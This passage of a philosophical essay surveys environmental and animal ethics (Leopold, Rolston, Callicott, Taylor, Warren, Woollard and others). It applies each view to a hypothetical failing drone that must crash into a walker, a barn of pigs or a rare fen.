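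Leopold's standard is also hard to apply to a fen. Conservationists often mow or graze fens to keep trees out, preserving the fen by preventing a natural change. Mowing is right if stability means keeping the present plants, but it may be wrong if integrity means letting natural processes run. The standard is clearer when a drone would destroy the fen, but even then it gives no way to weigh a person's safety against the fen. Regan called views like Leopold's "environmental fascism" because they seem to allow sacrificing individuals, even humans, for the good of the whole.

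### Rolston's systemic value

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III tried to explain what is valuable about natural wholes without treating them as large organisms. He accepted that much of the apparent harmony in an ecosystem is superficial and that its members are mostly competing. What impressed him was that this competition produces living things and new kinds of living things. He called the value of the productive process systemic value, to distinguish it from both the value of each product and the usefulness of one product to another. His reasoning can be put like this:

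1. Living things have intrinsic value.
2. Ecosystems and evolution produced them and continue to produce more.
3. A process that produces things with intrinsic value has a value of its own.
4. So ecosystems have a value of their own.

The third premise is doubtful. The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs made room for many of the mammals alive today, but nobody thinks the asteroid had intrinsic value. Rolston could answer that it was a single event, while a fen is still producing living things. But if the fen matters because of what it will produce, its value looks instrumental, like that of a seed bank.

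Rolston's stronger reason is closer to religious reverence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his perspective quasi-religious because he holds that natural processes deserve respect as part of a nature, or God, that is itself valuable. The argument about production adds little for people who share this reverence and is unlikely to persuade those who don't.

Rolston's view gives some guidance about which ecosystems matter most. He argued that it would be wrong to wipe out a rare butterfly species to raise the price of specimens that collectors already own. He thought a species is usually worth more than a single specimen because losing a species closes off genetic possibilities. By the same reasoning, destroying a fen that contains plants found nowhere else would be much worse than destroying one whose plants are common.

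### Whether anything can be good or bad for a fen

A fen has no point of view, so it is hard to see how its destruction could be bad for it. Neil Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, sets out the individualist argument, which extends Feinberg's point about interests. He presents it as an argument about rights, and in a slightly shortened form it runs:

1. Only things with interests can have rights.
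2. Only things that can fare well or badly have interests.
3. Only sentient things can fare well or badly.
4. Ecosystems are not sentient.
5. So ecosystems cannot have rights.

Defenders of ecosystems usually attack the third premise. A plant grows towards the light and draws nutrients from the soil, and it seems natural to say that poison would harm it. If a plant can have a good of its own without being aware of it, perhaps an ecosystem can too. Lawrence Johnson argued that ecosystems have interests in this sense because they can come under stress, lose complexity and lose their identity.

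Philosophers disagree about whether the pot plant itself has interests. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, discusses a challenge to claims that plants have interests, derived from the philosopher Wayne Sumner. The challenge is that something can be in good condition without that being good *for* it. For example, a knife is better when it is sharp, but sharpness does not benefit the knife.

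Harley Cahen denied that ecosystems have interests, even if individual plants do, because he thought ecosystems' apparent goals were by-products of what their members do. In a fen, dead plants rot slowly in the waterlogged ground and form peat, which holds water and so suits the next generation of mosses. Staying wet can look like the fen's goal, but it is a by-product of each moss's growth. On a common account of biological function, a heart is for pumping blood because pumping helped ancestors with hearts to survive and reproduce. Fens don't reproduce in that way, so no similar history explains why they hold water.

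On this account of function, a bacterium built in a laboratory to match a natural one molecule for molecule would have no goals, because it would have no evolutionary history. We could avoid this awkward result by saying that anything that behaves in a goal-directed way has goals. But then the cargo drone would have goals too, since it corrects its own height and heading. Crashing would be bad for it, and we would have to weigh that harm alongside the harm to the humans, animals and ecosystem.

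Neil Williams thinks most environmentalists would be reluctant to give rights to cars and radiators on these grounds. They could say that a machine's goals belong to the people who made it. That excludes the drone but not the fen, which nobody designed. It doesn't answer Cahen, though, who doubts that the fen has goals at all.

Companies can also seem to have goals, and comparing a fen to a company partly supports giving the fen rights. We accept that companies, universities and states have rights, although none of them is sentient. Neil Williams argues that rights can rest partly on other people's interests. A journalist has a right to protect sources mainly because the public benefits from a free press. Because people and other organisms benefit from a fen, a law could likewise give it a right against destruction. Williams accepts that the duty not to destroy the fen would be owed to it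 only because an institution made it so. When a company closes, we worry about its staff and creditors. The company's rights do not make its closure bad for the company in the way that being burned is bad for a pig.

Cahen's objection is hard to answer, and unless it is answered, the individualist has the better case about interests. The fen may still have intrinsic value, though. Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, points out that a thing can be valued for its own sake without being something anyone can wrong. Destroying a painting, for example, may wrong the people who value it but not the painting itself. An ecosystem could likewise have intrinsic value in what he calls the weak sense. He thinks this sense is defensible but too weak to support a duty that binds people who do not care about ecosystems.

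### Taylor's middle position

The American philosopher Paul Taylor gave moral standing to every organism but not to ecosystems. He called living things "teleological centers of life", meaning that each strives, knowingly or not, towards its own good, which is the full development of its biological powers. A moss can therefore have standing, while the fen's water balance matters only because mosses and other organisms need it. Palmer, in *A Bibliographical Essay on Environmental Ethics*, describes a related view held by the British philosopher Robin Attfield, who gives moral standing to all organisms that can flourish but places the value in their flourishing rather than in the organisms themselves.

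Critics ask why we should care about a plant's fate if the plant doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that worming is good for a cat even though the cat doesn't know what worming is. This example does little to support the case for plants, because a cat with worms may eventually feel ill. A sentientist, who thinks only beings that can feel matter morally, can therefore explain why worming is good for the cat without saying anything about plants.

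Taylor treats organisms as equals, with priority principles for conflicts between them, while Attfield gives some much more weight than others. On either view, it is hard to explain why a rare fen should matter more than a common one. An ordinary wet meadow of the same size may contain as many plants, and if each plant counts for itself, it doesn't matter whether others of its kind grow elsewhere. If the fen became a reedbed after the crash, new organisms would replace the old ones. Taylor could regret each death, but he could not count the fen's disappearance as a further loss in itself.

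### Usefulness, irreversibility and rarity

Even if the fen has only instrumental value, that value can be large. Besides filtering water and pleasing botanists, a fen can slow floods and store carbon in its peat. Animals elsewhere may also depend on it, such as fish downstream that need the water it releases. But Newman observes that people may judge an ecosystem less useful than whatever would replace it, such as a hydroelectric dam on a river.

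The fen's benefits could last for centuries, so most of the people who would gain from it may not be born yet. We don't know whether they will care about fens, but that is a weaker reason to disregard this one than it seems, because its loss would be irreversible. Peat typically builds up by about a millimetre a year, so a metre of it takes roughly a thousand years to form.

Economists can show why irreversibility matters. Suppose the fen will prove to be worth either 100 or nothing to future people, with equal chances, while farming the land would be worth 60. The fen is worth 50 on average, so farming it now looks better. But if people can wait without losing anything until they know the fen's value, they will keep it if it is worth 100 and farm the land if it is worth nothing. Waiting is therefore worth (100 + 60)/2 = 80 on average, or 20 more than farming now. Destroying the fen removes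 this choice, even if the fen later proves worthless.

The deaths of the walker and the pigs would be as irreversible as the loss of the fen. But the fen may be one of few like it, or the only one, whereas other pigs will go on living if these 20 die.

Rarity usually matters because it makes something else of value harder to replace. It has no value in itself, and people don't want to preserve a disease just because it is rare. If a region has a thousand fens, losing one still leaves seeds to restore it and other places to study, but losing the last one leaves neither. For someone who values kinds of ecosystem for their own sake, losing the last fen also means losing a kind. Someone who sees no other value in the fen has no reason to value it for being rare.

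### What is lost on each view, and double counting

| View | What would be lost with the fen |
|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Its benefits to present and future people |
| Sentientism | Those benefits, plus its benefits to sentient animals elsewhere |
| Biocentrism | All of these, plus the life of each moss, sedge and other organism in the fen |
| Ecocentrism | All of these, plus the fen itself as a community or a productive process |
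| Weak intrinsic value | Its benefits, plus something valuable for its own sake, though the fen is not wronged |

The table makes it easy to count the same loss twice. This happens when someone enters the fen's benefits and then adds a second amount for its "ecological integrity", when the only reason for valuing integrity is that an intact fen provides those benefits. Entering both instrumental and intrinsic value is fine when they are separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher, who is useful to her pupils and also has value as a person.

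This mistake could change where the drone goes. Suppose, just for the arithmetic, that the fen's benefits are worth 18 human life-years. With a 0.5 chance of destruction, the expected loss is 9, which is less than the 12 on the footpath, so the drone should steer into the fen. If an assessor adds another 18 for integrity, the expected loss becomes 18 and the drone should stay on course, although nothing about the fen has changed.

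The assessor can use Routley's example as a test by imagining that everyone who benefits from the fen has gone and asking whether its integrity would still deserve an entry. If it would not, "integrity" referred only to those benefits.

An ecocentrist can make a similar mistake by counting each moss and then the fen, without explaining what the fen adds. Rolston could say the fen adds the capacity to produce more mosses after these die, but then those future mosses should not be counted separately.

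## Killing animals or risking people to save an ecosystem

If the fen matters for its own sake, saving it may mean sacrificing something else that matters. Conservationists already make choices like this when they shoot deer to protect woodland or poison rats to protect seabirds. Some of the arguments for shooting deer seem to apply to people as well.

### Animal liberation against the land ethic

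In "Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair" (1980), Callicott argued that defending animals and defending the environment are different causes that often conflict. The familiar debate was between people who gave moral standing only to humans and people, including Singer, who extended it to every animal that can suffer. Callicott thought both sides started with individuals and disagreed only about which ones qualify. He placed Leopold's land ethic at the third corner of the triangle because it makes the good of the whole biotic community the measure of right and wrong.

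He compared the community to a body. Hard exercise stresses and kills some of a person's cells, yet it is good for the person, so the good of a whole is not just the sum of what is good for its parts. But a deer, unlike a cell, has experiences, so its death needs more justification.

Callicott drew some striking practical conclusions:

- Where deer are damaging their surroundings, killing some of them may be a duty.
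- It can be right to trap beavers and remove their dams to keep silt out of a clear stream.
- A honeybee can have a stronger claim than a rabbit, because the community depends on what bees do and rabbits are plentiful.
- A farmer who lets his cows enjoy the shade of a steep wood above a trout stream may be acting wrongly, because they will ruin the wood and the stream.

Callicott ranked domestic animals lowest. He called them living artefacts and thought a herd of pigs at least as bad for the landscape as a fleet of off-road vehicles. On this view, the drone should hit the barn rather than the fen. The sanctuary's pigs live indoors and may not be harming the landscape, but their deaths would then be neutral rather than good, so the drone should still hit the barn.

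In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, Sagoff (1984) argued that nobody can consistently support both animal liberation and environmentalism. Almost everyone agrees that people should not be cruel to animals, so he thought a distinctive animal ethic had to go further and require us to relieve animals' suffering, whatever its cause, when we reasonably can. Most of that suffering happens in the wild, where most animals die young from hunger, cold, disease or predators. A consistent follower of Singer should therefore want to put out grain laced with contraceptives, heat animals' dens and turn national parks into well-run farms. Sagoff said animal liberationists have to take these proposals seriously, while environmentalists have to find them absurd.

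He did not think basing the argument on rights instead of suffering would help. If animals have the same basic rights as people, society must protect them from starvation and violence as well as refrain from causing either. Rights also belong to individuals rather than species. A whale does not gain a new right when its species becomes endangered, so its rights cannot explain why we should make a special effort to save the last few whales.

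Sagoff is right about the whale, but his point about rescue is weaker. Regan thinks animals have rights against moral agents, and a wolf is not a moral agent, so it violates no rights when it kills a deer. On his view, wildlife managers should mostly leave wild animals alone. Regan then has to explain why we should rescue a child but not a deer from a wolf, but his view doesn't require turning parks into farms. Sagoff also concludes too quickly that nobody can hold two aims that can conflict, since parents can care about two children who need different things.

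### Two attempts at reconciliation

Without predators, deer can outgrow their food supply, then starve and strip the plants that other species need. The American philosopher Gary Varner used the term "therapeutic hunting" for hunting that prevents this, and argued that animal advocates can accept it. Suppose 40 deer in a herd of 100 would starve over the winter, but only five would starve if hunters shot 25 in the autumn. Singer's utilitarianism favours the hunt because 30 deer would die instead of 40, and a good shot kills faster than hunger. Varner thought that Regan's miniride principle could support the hunt too, although Regan himself opposed hunting.

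This agreement depends on the numbers. Feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, thrived by eating endangered plants that grew nowhere else. Killing the goats helped the plants without benefiting the herd. Rolston defended the killing, but someone who gives moral standing only to sentient beings would have to defend it by showing that it benefited other animals or people.

Protecting a habitat for the sake of its animals also means choosing between animals. Callicott (1998), in *'Back Together Again' Again*, gives the example of the northern spotted owl, which may need old forest, and deer, which thrive on the young shoots that grow after loggers clear it.

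In 1998, Dale Jamieson attempted a more ambitious reconciliation. He recalled Callicott's harsh words about domestic animals and their defenders, but tried to show that animal liberation can itself be an environmental ethic. According to Callicott, Jamieson gives primary intrinsic value to creatures whose lives can go better or worse from their own point of view. Other things, such as forests, have derivative intrinsic value when those creatures value them for their own sake.

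Derivative value can sometimes take priority. Jamieson's example is Winston Churchill's wartime evacuation of artworks from London, which used resources that could have saved lives. If the evacuation was right, saving the fen could in principle justify killing pigs or putting a person at some risk. Callicott replies that we still need to know when derivative value should take priority. The example also involves failing to save people, which many find easier to justify than steering a drone into a barn.

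By then, Callicott had rejected many of the conclusions of his 1980 article. He and Jamieson agreed that people should stop eating meat, but Callicott's reason was to free land for wild animals. He pointed out that cattle and pigs would almost disappear if nobody bred them for food, which he thought was awkward for people who wanted to save them.

### What changes between the tracks

In their case of the drying lake and the river that could refill it, Latombe and colleagues put beavers on both tracks and keep the cause of death the same, so that only the numbers differ. They then describe four ways in which the two sides of a real decision can be unequal:

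- Numbers: A trophy hunter may kill one animal to pay for the protection of many, while a campaign against an invasive species may kill more animals than it saves.
- Victims: The animals may belong to species that people value differently because of their sentience, rarity, charm or cultural importance.
- Impacts: One option may kill a few animals while the other injures many or makes their lives worse.
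- Time and place: One harm may be immediate and nearby, and the other distant or delayed. People tend to give distant and delayed harms less weight.

The falling-drone case has all four. It requires comparing one person with 20 pigs and a fen, and death with the loss of a habitat. The crash would harm the walker or the pigs at once, whereas people might go without the fen's benefits for centuries. We therefore can't settle this case by extending our decision about the beavers.

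Individualists count deaths, while holists look at the share of a population lost. Suppose the lake holds 300 beavers out of 100,000 and the river holds the last 50 members of a rare subspecies. An individualist will divert the river, because 50 deaths are better than 300. A holist will leave the river alone, because losing 0.3 per cent of a common kind is better than losing all of a rare one.

Both calculations are correct, but each measure leaves something out. An individualist who looks only at the total number of deaths treats the last 50 beavers of their kind like any other 50, while a holist who looks only at the share lost treats two deaths in a population of four as no better than 50,000 in a population of 100,000. If the fen is one of five left, a holist will see a possible loss of 20 per cent of the remaining fens of its kind and give the pigs almost no weight.

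### Culling and compassionate conservation

Culling is the hard case because the manager intends to kill the animals. Latombe and colleagues represent it with a trolley that will cause terrible injuries but not death. In one version, a bystander can painlessly kill the animal on the track before the trolley hits it. In another, the trolley is heading for a group, and killing one member triggers a switch that sends the trolley down an empty track.

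The first version is a mercy killing. In the second, the bystander also uses the animal's death to save the others, much as Thomson's surgeon would use the healthy visitor. A manager dealing with an epidemic may do both, killing sick animals to end their suffering and healthy ones to stop the disease spreading.

Compassionate conservation is a movement of scientists and ethicists who think conservation should respect individual wild animals as well as populations. Arian Wallach, Marc Bekoff and other advocates start from the rule "first, do no harm". They generally oppose killing sentient animals to protect others, and prefer methods such as fences, guard dogs and fertility control. They also think an animal matters no less if people introduced its species to the area. Latombe and colleagues report that critics have objected to culling even when managers meant it to spare the whole population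 later suffering.

Other conservation scientists reply that refusing to kill also lets animals die. Rats that reach an island by ship can eat seabird chicks alive until the colony is gone. If the birds breed nowhere else, the species goes extinct. Compassion is a reason both to save the chicks and to spare the rats, so it can't by itself rule out culling the rats. A constraint against killing could, but it needs a separate argument. Yasha Rohwer and Emma Marris used hypothetical cases to clarify what compassionate conservationists would allow.

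Advocates can also object to how managers cull. The usual rat poisons take days to kill and can harm other animals, and some culls fail. These are good reasons to oppose a particular cull, but they do not apply when a cull would work and nothing else would. Seabirds have recovered on many islands after people removed the rats.

The arguments for culling do little to justify steering into the barn. Deer and rats cause the damage culling is meant to prevent, but the pigs pose no danger to the fen. Someone could therefore support every cull described here and still object to killing the pigs. A compassionate conservationist would presumably steer into the fen, which contains no sentient animals.

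### Whether wild ecosystems contain more suffering than happiness

Sagoff left it open whether anyone should take his heated dens seriously. Oscar Horta and Catia Faria, two philosophers who write about wild animals, do think we should try to help them. Their case raises a troubling possibility about conservation:

1. Suffering is equally bad whether people or natural processes cause it.
2. Most animals belong to species that produce far more young than can survive.
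3. Many of the young can suffer, and they die before they have had much chance to enjoy anything.
4. So in many ecosystems there is probably more suffering than happiness.
5. So preserving an ecosystem may preserve something that is, on balance, bad for the animals in it.

Sagoff supports the second premise with rough figures. A trout might produce 20,000 young in her lifetime and a cod a million or more. If the population stays level, only one survives for each parent.

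The step from the third premise to the fourth is uncertain. Suppose 19,998 young trout each suffer for ten minutes as they die, or about 139 days in total, and the two survivors each enjoy four years. For the suffering to outweigh the enjoyment, a minute of dying would have to be about 21 times as bad as an ordinary minute of a trout's life is good. That seems possible. But if only one in ten of the young can feel anything when it dies, it would have to be about 210 times as bad. Nobody knows the right numbers, and they probably vary a lot between species.

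Even if true, the fourth premise does not imply that we should destroy ecosystems. Draining a marsh kills the animals in it, often painfully, and whatever replaces it may contain just as much suffering. Horta and Faria recommend helping wild animals where we know how, for example by vaccinating them, and doing more research before attempting anything larger.

Some environmentalists reject this way of thinking altogether. Jamieson quotes Callicott's complaint in 1980 that the humane movement's values seemed to reveal a "life-loathing philosophy". Callicott was right that pain helps keep animals alive, but that does not explain why an animal's suffering should stop mattering when no person caused it.

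The fen has no sentient animals, so the argument gives no reason to welcome its loss. It might even give a reason to save the fen. If the crash left a pool, frogs could spawn there. A frog can lay more than a thousand eggs, and most of the tadpoles would die young. Someone who thinks these lives would contain more suffering than happiness should accept this as a reason to protect the fen, even though it seems strange.

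### The charge of environmental fascism

If each deer matters less when there are too many deer, the same should be true of people. Callicott accepted this in 1980, when there were more than four billion people. He suggested that the human population should perhaps be about twice that of bears. He also cited the writer Edward Abbey, who said he would sooner shoot a man than a snake, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who opposed using roads or aircraft to rescue people injured in the wilderness. There are now more than eight billion people, so on this reasoning the walker matters even less than she would have in 1980.

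Regan called this kind of view environmental fascism. Hassan (2021), in *Inherit the Wasteland*, distinguishes two possible meanings of the phrase. The first is a political ideology of race, homeland and strong leadership, which ecological holism does not entail because it ranks no race or nation above another. The second is a willingness to restrict people's fundamental rights when exercising those rights harms the environment. Hassan thinks the second meaning captures the real worry.

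The argument against holism is simple:

1. If only the good of the ecological whole matters, we may kill people whenever their deaths would benefit it enough.
2. We may not.
3. So the good of the ecological whole is not all that matters.

Most people will accept the second premise, and the conclusion follows. But the argument does not refute the view that ecosystems matter as well as people. Hassan describes Eric Katz's distinction between two kinds of holism. In one, the ecosystem is like an organism whose members matter only for what they contribute to it, so anything that does the same job can replace them, and the walker is expendable. In the other, the ecosystem is like a community whose members also matter individually, which does not imply that the walker is expendable.

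People who care only about humans may also have to restrict rights to protect the environment. Hassan argues that the longer people put off cutting their carbon emissions, the harsher the restrictions they may need later to keep the planet habitable. On a smaller scale, if the fen supplied a town's only clean water, an anthropocentrist could leave the drone heading for the footpath and accept a 0.3 risk to the walker.

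### Callicott's second-order principles

Callicott, in *The Land Ethic*, replies to the charge by arguing that Leopold meant to add to our existing duties and not to replace them. A citizen who owes taxes to her country still has duties to her parents. In the same way, belonging to a biotic community doesn't cancel anyone's duty to respect human rights. Since these duties can conflict, he proposes two second-order principles, which rank other moral principles:

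- Duties that come from older and more intimate communities take priority over duties that come from newer and more impersonal ones.
- Duties that stronger interests create take priority over duties that weaker interests create.

The second principle can override the first. For example, parents should usually put their own children first, but they should not buy them luxuries while other children in the town go hungry.

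Callicott also applies the principles to Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in occupied France who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The first principle favours staying, and the second favours fighting, because France faces destruction and his mother faces only despair. But if she were Jewish and the Nazis would murder her unless he hid her, he should stay.

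Varner objected that Callicott's followers would have to vote against protecting the spotted owl's forest if doing so put loggers out of work, since the loggers belong to a closer community. Callicott answers that the second principle supports protecting the forest, because loggers can find other work but an extinct species cannot be replaced. He adds that if the choice were between killing thousands of loggers and felling millions of old trees, saving the loggers would take priority.

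That seems to give the walker priority over the fen. But she faces only a risk of death, and Callicott does not explain how to weigh risks. In the Sartre case, he thinks the young man should fight despite the risk of dying, but the young man would be choosing that risk, unlike the walker.

The principles give no clear answer when the choice is between the pigs and the fen. Callicott places farm animals in a "mixed" community of people and domestic animals, an idea he takes from the philosopher Mary Midgley. This community is more intimate than the biotic one, but he says the biotic one is older, so the two parts of the first principle conflict. The second principle requires us to compare the pigs' interest in living with the fen's interest in surviving. But Callicott denies that ecosystems have interests, and in *The Land Ethic* he uses the word "for lack of a better word", so it is hard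 to tell which interest is stronger.

Hassan also reports the complaint that holists who add duties to individuals in this way are no longer holists. This suggests that Callicott escaped the charge of environmental fascism by giving up much of what had made his view distinctive, though that would not make his new theory false.

### Warren, Taylor and Rolston

The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren thought that no single feature explains why things matter morally. *A Pluralistic Humean Environmental Ethic* (Matzke, 2003) discusses her seven principles, which concern respect for life, cruelty, the rights of moral agents, the rights of other humans, ecological importance, membership of communities of humans and animals, and respect for what other people value.

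Warren allows an ecologically important plant or habitat to have a higher status than its own properties would justify, but only within limits set by human rights. The walker would therefore probably come before the fen. The principles conflict over the pigs. The rule against cruelty and the pigs' relationship with their keepers both protect them, but Warren allows people to kill sentient animals for sufficiently important reasons, which might include saving a rare fen.

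Warren wanted such cases to have a right answer. Matzke argues that some have none, because individuals and ecosystems matter for reasons that can't be compared on a single scale. He thinks compromise can then be morally legitimate and not just politically convenient. A planner can compromise by routing drones around both the barn and the fen, but that is no longer possible when a drone is falling and can only land on one or the other.

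Taylor treats organisms as equals and, as the course page Saylor Academy's *Anthropocentric vs. Non-Anthropocentric Environmental Ethics* explains, draws no moral principles from the "balance of nature". He offers five principles for conflicts between people and wild organisms:

- Self-defence: People may kill an organism that endangers them if they have no reasonable way to avoid it.
- Proportionality: An organism's basic interests, such as staying alive, outweigh trivial human interests that are incompatible with respect for nature, such as owning carved ivory.
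- Minimum wrong: People may pursue some valuable but non-basic projects, such as building a museum, if they do as little harm to wild organisms as possible.
- Distributive justice: When basic interests conflict, each side should get a fair share.
- Restitutive justice: People who harm wild organisms under minimum wrong or distributive justice owe compensation.

Delivering a parcel is usually a non-basic interest, so the minimum-wrong principle gives planners a reason to keep drones away from the fen. Once the drone is failing, however, the lives of the walker and the plants are at stake. The self-defence principle does not apply, because the plants are not endangering the walker. The distributive principle requires fair shares, which makes sense for land that people can divide or use in turns but is hard to apply to a crash. Taylor also treated domestic animals separately, so these principles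 do not cover the pigs.

In a 1996 essay, Rolston argued that people may sometimes protect a nature reserve instead of turning it into farmland, even when others are hungry. People already spend money on universities, concerts and Christmas presents while others go hungry, and he reasoned that if they may do that, they may sometimes save nature too. He also thought that clearing the land would do little lasting good where population growth and unfair distribution were causing hunger.

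The comparison with concerts is weak, because people may be wrong to spend so much on them. Singer thinks we should give much more to people in extreme poverty. Andrew Brennan, an environmental philosopher, objected that Rolston paid too little attention to the political causes of poverty. Rolston was also willing to compare humans to a cancer on the planet. Hassan reports that Robin Attfield criticised such talk because it discourages solidarity with vulnerable people.

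Rolston's argument also gives limited support for sending the drone towards a person, because refusing to farm a reserve withholds help, whereas sending the drone creates a danger. Callicott says Rolston gives every organism some intrinsic value, sentient animals more and humans more still, but sometimes puts endangered plants before animals. Rolston would therefore probably send the drone into the barn if the fen contained endangered plants.

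### Where each position sends the drone

| Position | Where the drone should go | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Callicott in 1980 | Not the fen; no determinate answer between footpath and barn | Neither the walker nor the pigs matter much to the biotic community |
| Singer's utilitarianism | Fen, if few sentient beings depend on it | The fen cannot suffer |
| Varner on therapeutic hunting | No determinate answer | The pigs are not damaging the fen |
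| Jamieson | No determinate answer | Derivative value sometimes wins, but he gives no rule for when |
| Compassionate conservation | Fen | It contains no sentient animals |
| Horta and Faria | Probably the fen | Only later animals could suffer there |
| Callicott's second-order principles | Probably not the footpath; no determinate answer between barn and fen | The human community comes first, but the other rankings conflict |
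| Warren | Probably not the footpath; no determinate answer between barn and fen | Human rights limit what people may do for ecosystems |
| Taylor | No determinate answer | Nobody can share out a crash fairly |
| Rolston | Probably the barn | People and endangered plants come before the pigs |

Most of these positions contain little about probability. If the walker's risk of death were one in 10,000 and the fen's destruction were certain, her expected loss would be 0.004 life-years, or about a day and a half. A utilitarian could leave the drone on course if the fen were worth more than that to people and animals. Callicott could reach the same result by treating her interest in avoiding such a small risk as weak, but he would need to say how large a risk must be to count as a threat to her life.

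## Steering harm towards a victim and letting it fall

Many people would object to steering the drone into the barn because they think putting someone in danger needs a stronger justification than leaving someone in danger. This view may rest on any of three distinctions, which can lead to different conclusions about the same crash.

A human decision is easier to consider first. Suppose a ranger can take over the failing drone's controls. He doesn't own the drone and did nothing to make it fail.

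### Killing and letting die

In *The New Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard describes a man called Bob who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital quickly. In the first version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who cannot get out of the way. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Intuitively, Bob may not push the boulder in the first version but may drive on in the second. In both, Bob can prevent Victor's death only by giving up his own life, so it seems to matter whether he kills Victor or lets him die.

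The doctrine of doing and allowing generalises this by holding that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. It does not excuse every case of allowing harm. For example, Bob would not be justified in leaving Victor to die just to avoid scratching his car.

Doing and allowing harm also differ from moving and keeping still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and Jonathan Bennett's example of a benefactor who lets a child starve by phoning to cancel a payment. Foot thought we do harm when we start a harmful sequence or keep it going, and allow harm when we remove a barrier to it or fail to stop it. On her account, the ranger allows harm to the walker if he leaves the controls alone, and does harm to the pigs if he steers into the barn.

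By contrast, if the company operating the drone is like Foot's tram driver, it will have killed the walker if the drone hits her. It is then choosing between two ways of doing harm, so the doctrine gives it no reason to prefer the drone's current course.

### Redirecting a threat and creating one

Thomson's passer-by at the switch is a problem for the doctrine because he seems to be allowed to kill one person rather than let five die. One explanation is that he only redirects an existing threat, whereas Thomson's surgeon creates a new one. Steering the drone into the barn would also redirect an existing threat. But if the ranger instead sent up a second drone to knock the first clear of the path, knowing that the second would then crash into the barn, he would be creating a new threat to the pigs. Someone who relies on this distinction might let him steer but forbid him to use the second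 drone, though the same number of pigs would die.

Even redirecting a threat needs a justification. Frances Kamm imagines five people on each track and points out that the passer-by must not turn the tram from one group to the other. If the tram's existing course made no difference, he could choose either track.

In 2008, Thomson went further and argued that the passer-by may not turn the tram at all. Few of us would turn it onto ourselves if we could, and she thought someone who won't sacrifice himself may not sacrifice a stranger, just as he may not steal a wallet to give to charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William FitzPatrick replied that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but that there is still a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths. If Thomson was right, any permission the ranger has to steer the drone into the barn must come from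 the fact that its occupants are pigs, not from the fact that he is only redirecting the drone.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, the pigs' deaths would be a side effect, because steering the drone into an empty barn would save the walker just as well. But suppose the drone is carrying a heart for a transplant, and the ranger aims at the pigs so that their bodies will cushion the heart. This plan works only if the pigs are there, so the doctrine counts more heavily against it, even if it kills no more pigs than the first.

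Intending a death is different from causing it. If the ranger recognises the walker as an enemy and leaves the drone alone because he wants her dead, he intends her death but only allows it.

### Who the constraints protect

So far, the pigs have had the same protection as Victor, but many philosophers doubt that animals should have as much protection as people. Nozick summed up one alternative as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", though he did not endorse it. Thomson remarked in passing that it would probably be permissible to kill one chicken to save five.

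Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, distinguish six views, which differ about the following three kinds of sacrifice.

| View | Some humans to save more humans | Some animals to save more animals | Animals to save humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Kant's view | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Cross-species deontology | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
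| Nozick's hybrid view | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Multi-level uniform deontology | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Multi-level weighted deontology | Depends on the numbers; strong constraint | Depends on the numbers; weaker constraint | Permitted |

According to *Utilitarianism and Practical Ethics*, utilitarians deny that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it, because the victim suffers just as much either way. They can still agree that doing harm often has worse effects, for example by encouraging others to do the same.

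Kant's view and Nozick's hybrid have the same entries for different reasons. Kant thought that animals did not matter for their own sake and that needless cruelty to them was wrong because it makes people more likely to mistreat each other. On the hybrid view, the pigs' suffering counts fully, and people may cause it only when doing so prevents a greater loss.

Cross-species deontology applies the same constraints to harming humans and harming animals, and Regan's position is broadly of this kind. Both multi-level views rank humans above animals. In the uniform version, the constraint against sacrificing a pig to save other pigs is as strong as the one against sacrificing a human to save other humans, but people may sacrifice pigs to save humans. In the weighted version, the constraints are weaker for beings that rank lower. Kahane and Caviola think this version comes closest to what most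 people believe.

### Whether constraints come in degrees

Kagan argues for weighted constraints in the same way he argues for a hierarchy of moral status. Constraints protect people because of features such as autonomy. Many animals have such features to a lesser degree, so constraints should protect those animals too, but less strongly.

His example of autonomy in animals is a dog that decides whether to chase its tail or a squirrel. He measures the strength of a right by how much good would outweigh it. Perhaps we would have to save a thousand people to justify killing one, but only five dogs to justify killing one dog.

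A Kantian can reply that the dog lacks the relevant kind of autonomy. On this view, people are owed protection because they can ask whether they ought to do something and act on the answer. A dog choosing between chasing its tail and chasing a squirrel does not do this even to a small degree. Even if the ability does come in degrees, everyone who has enough of it could be owed the same protection, just as everyone who passes a driving test gets the same licence whatever their score.

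The licence comparison shows that a threshold is possible, but not where it should be or why everyone below it should get no protection. It also raises the problem of species overlap again, since babies cannot act on moral reasons either. A Kantian who protects babies fully must justify that protection in some other way, and the justification may also apply to pigs.

Woollard (2021), in *Utilitarianism for animals*, offers a basis for constraints that requires less of animals. She argues that my body would not really belong to me if other people could damage it whenever that did more good than harm, or if I had to put it at their service whenever they needed it. I therefore need both constraints against others harming me and permission to let some harms happen.

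A cow acts through her body and feels what others do to it, and how well her life goes depends partly on its condition. Woollard concludes that a cow's body belongs to her too, though her claim to it is weaker than a person's. Woollard points out that if cows had no such claim, we would be allowed to kill one to save another simply because we preferred the colour of the other's coat. Killing a cow for that reason does seem to wrong her, but this only shows that a constraint should forbid pointless swaps, and even a very weak constraint would do that.

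The permission to let harm happen matters even if no constraints protect animals. The philosopher Alison Hills noticed a difficulty for anyone who sees no difference between doing and allowing harm to animals. On that view, if I may pursue my career and let lions eat hundreds of zebras, then I may also inflict the same pain on hundreds of zebras for the sake of my career. Woollard avoids this by saying that I need not use my body and resources to help the zebras, which limits my duty to rescue them but does not permit me to hurt them.

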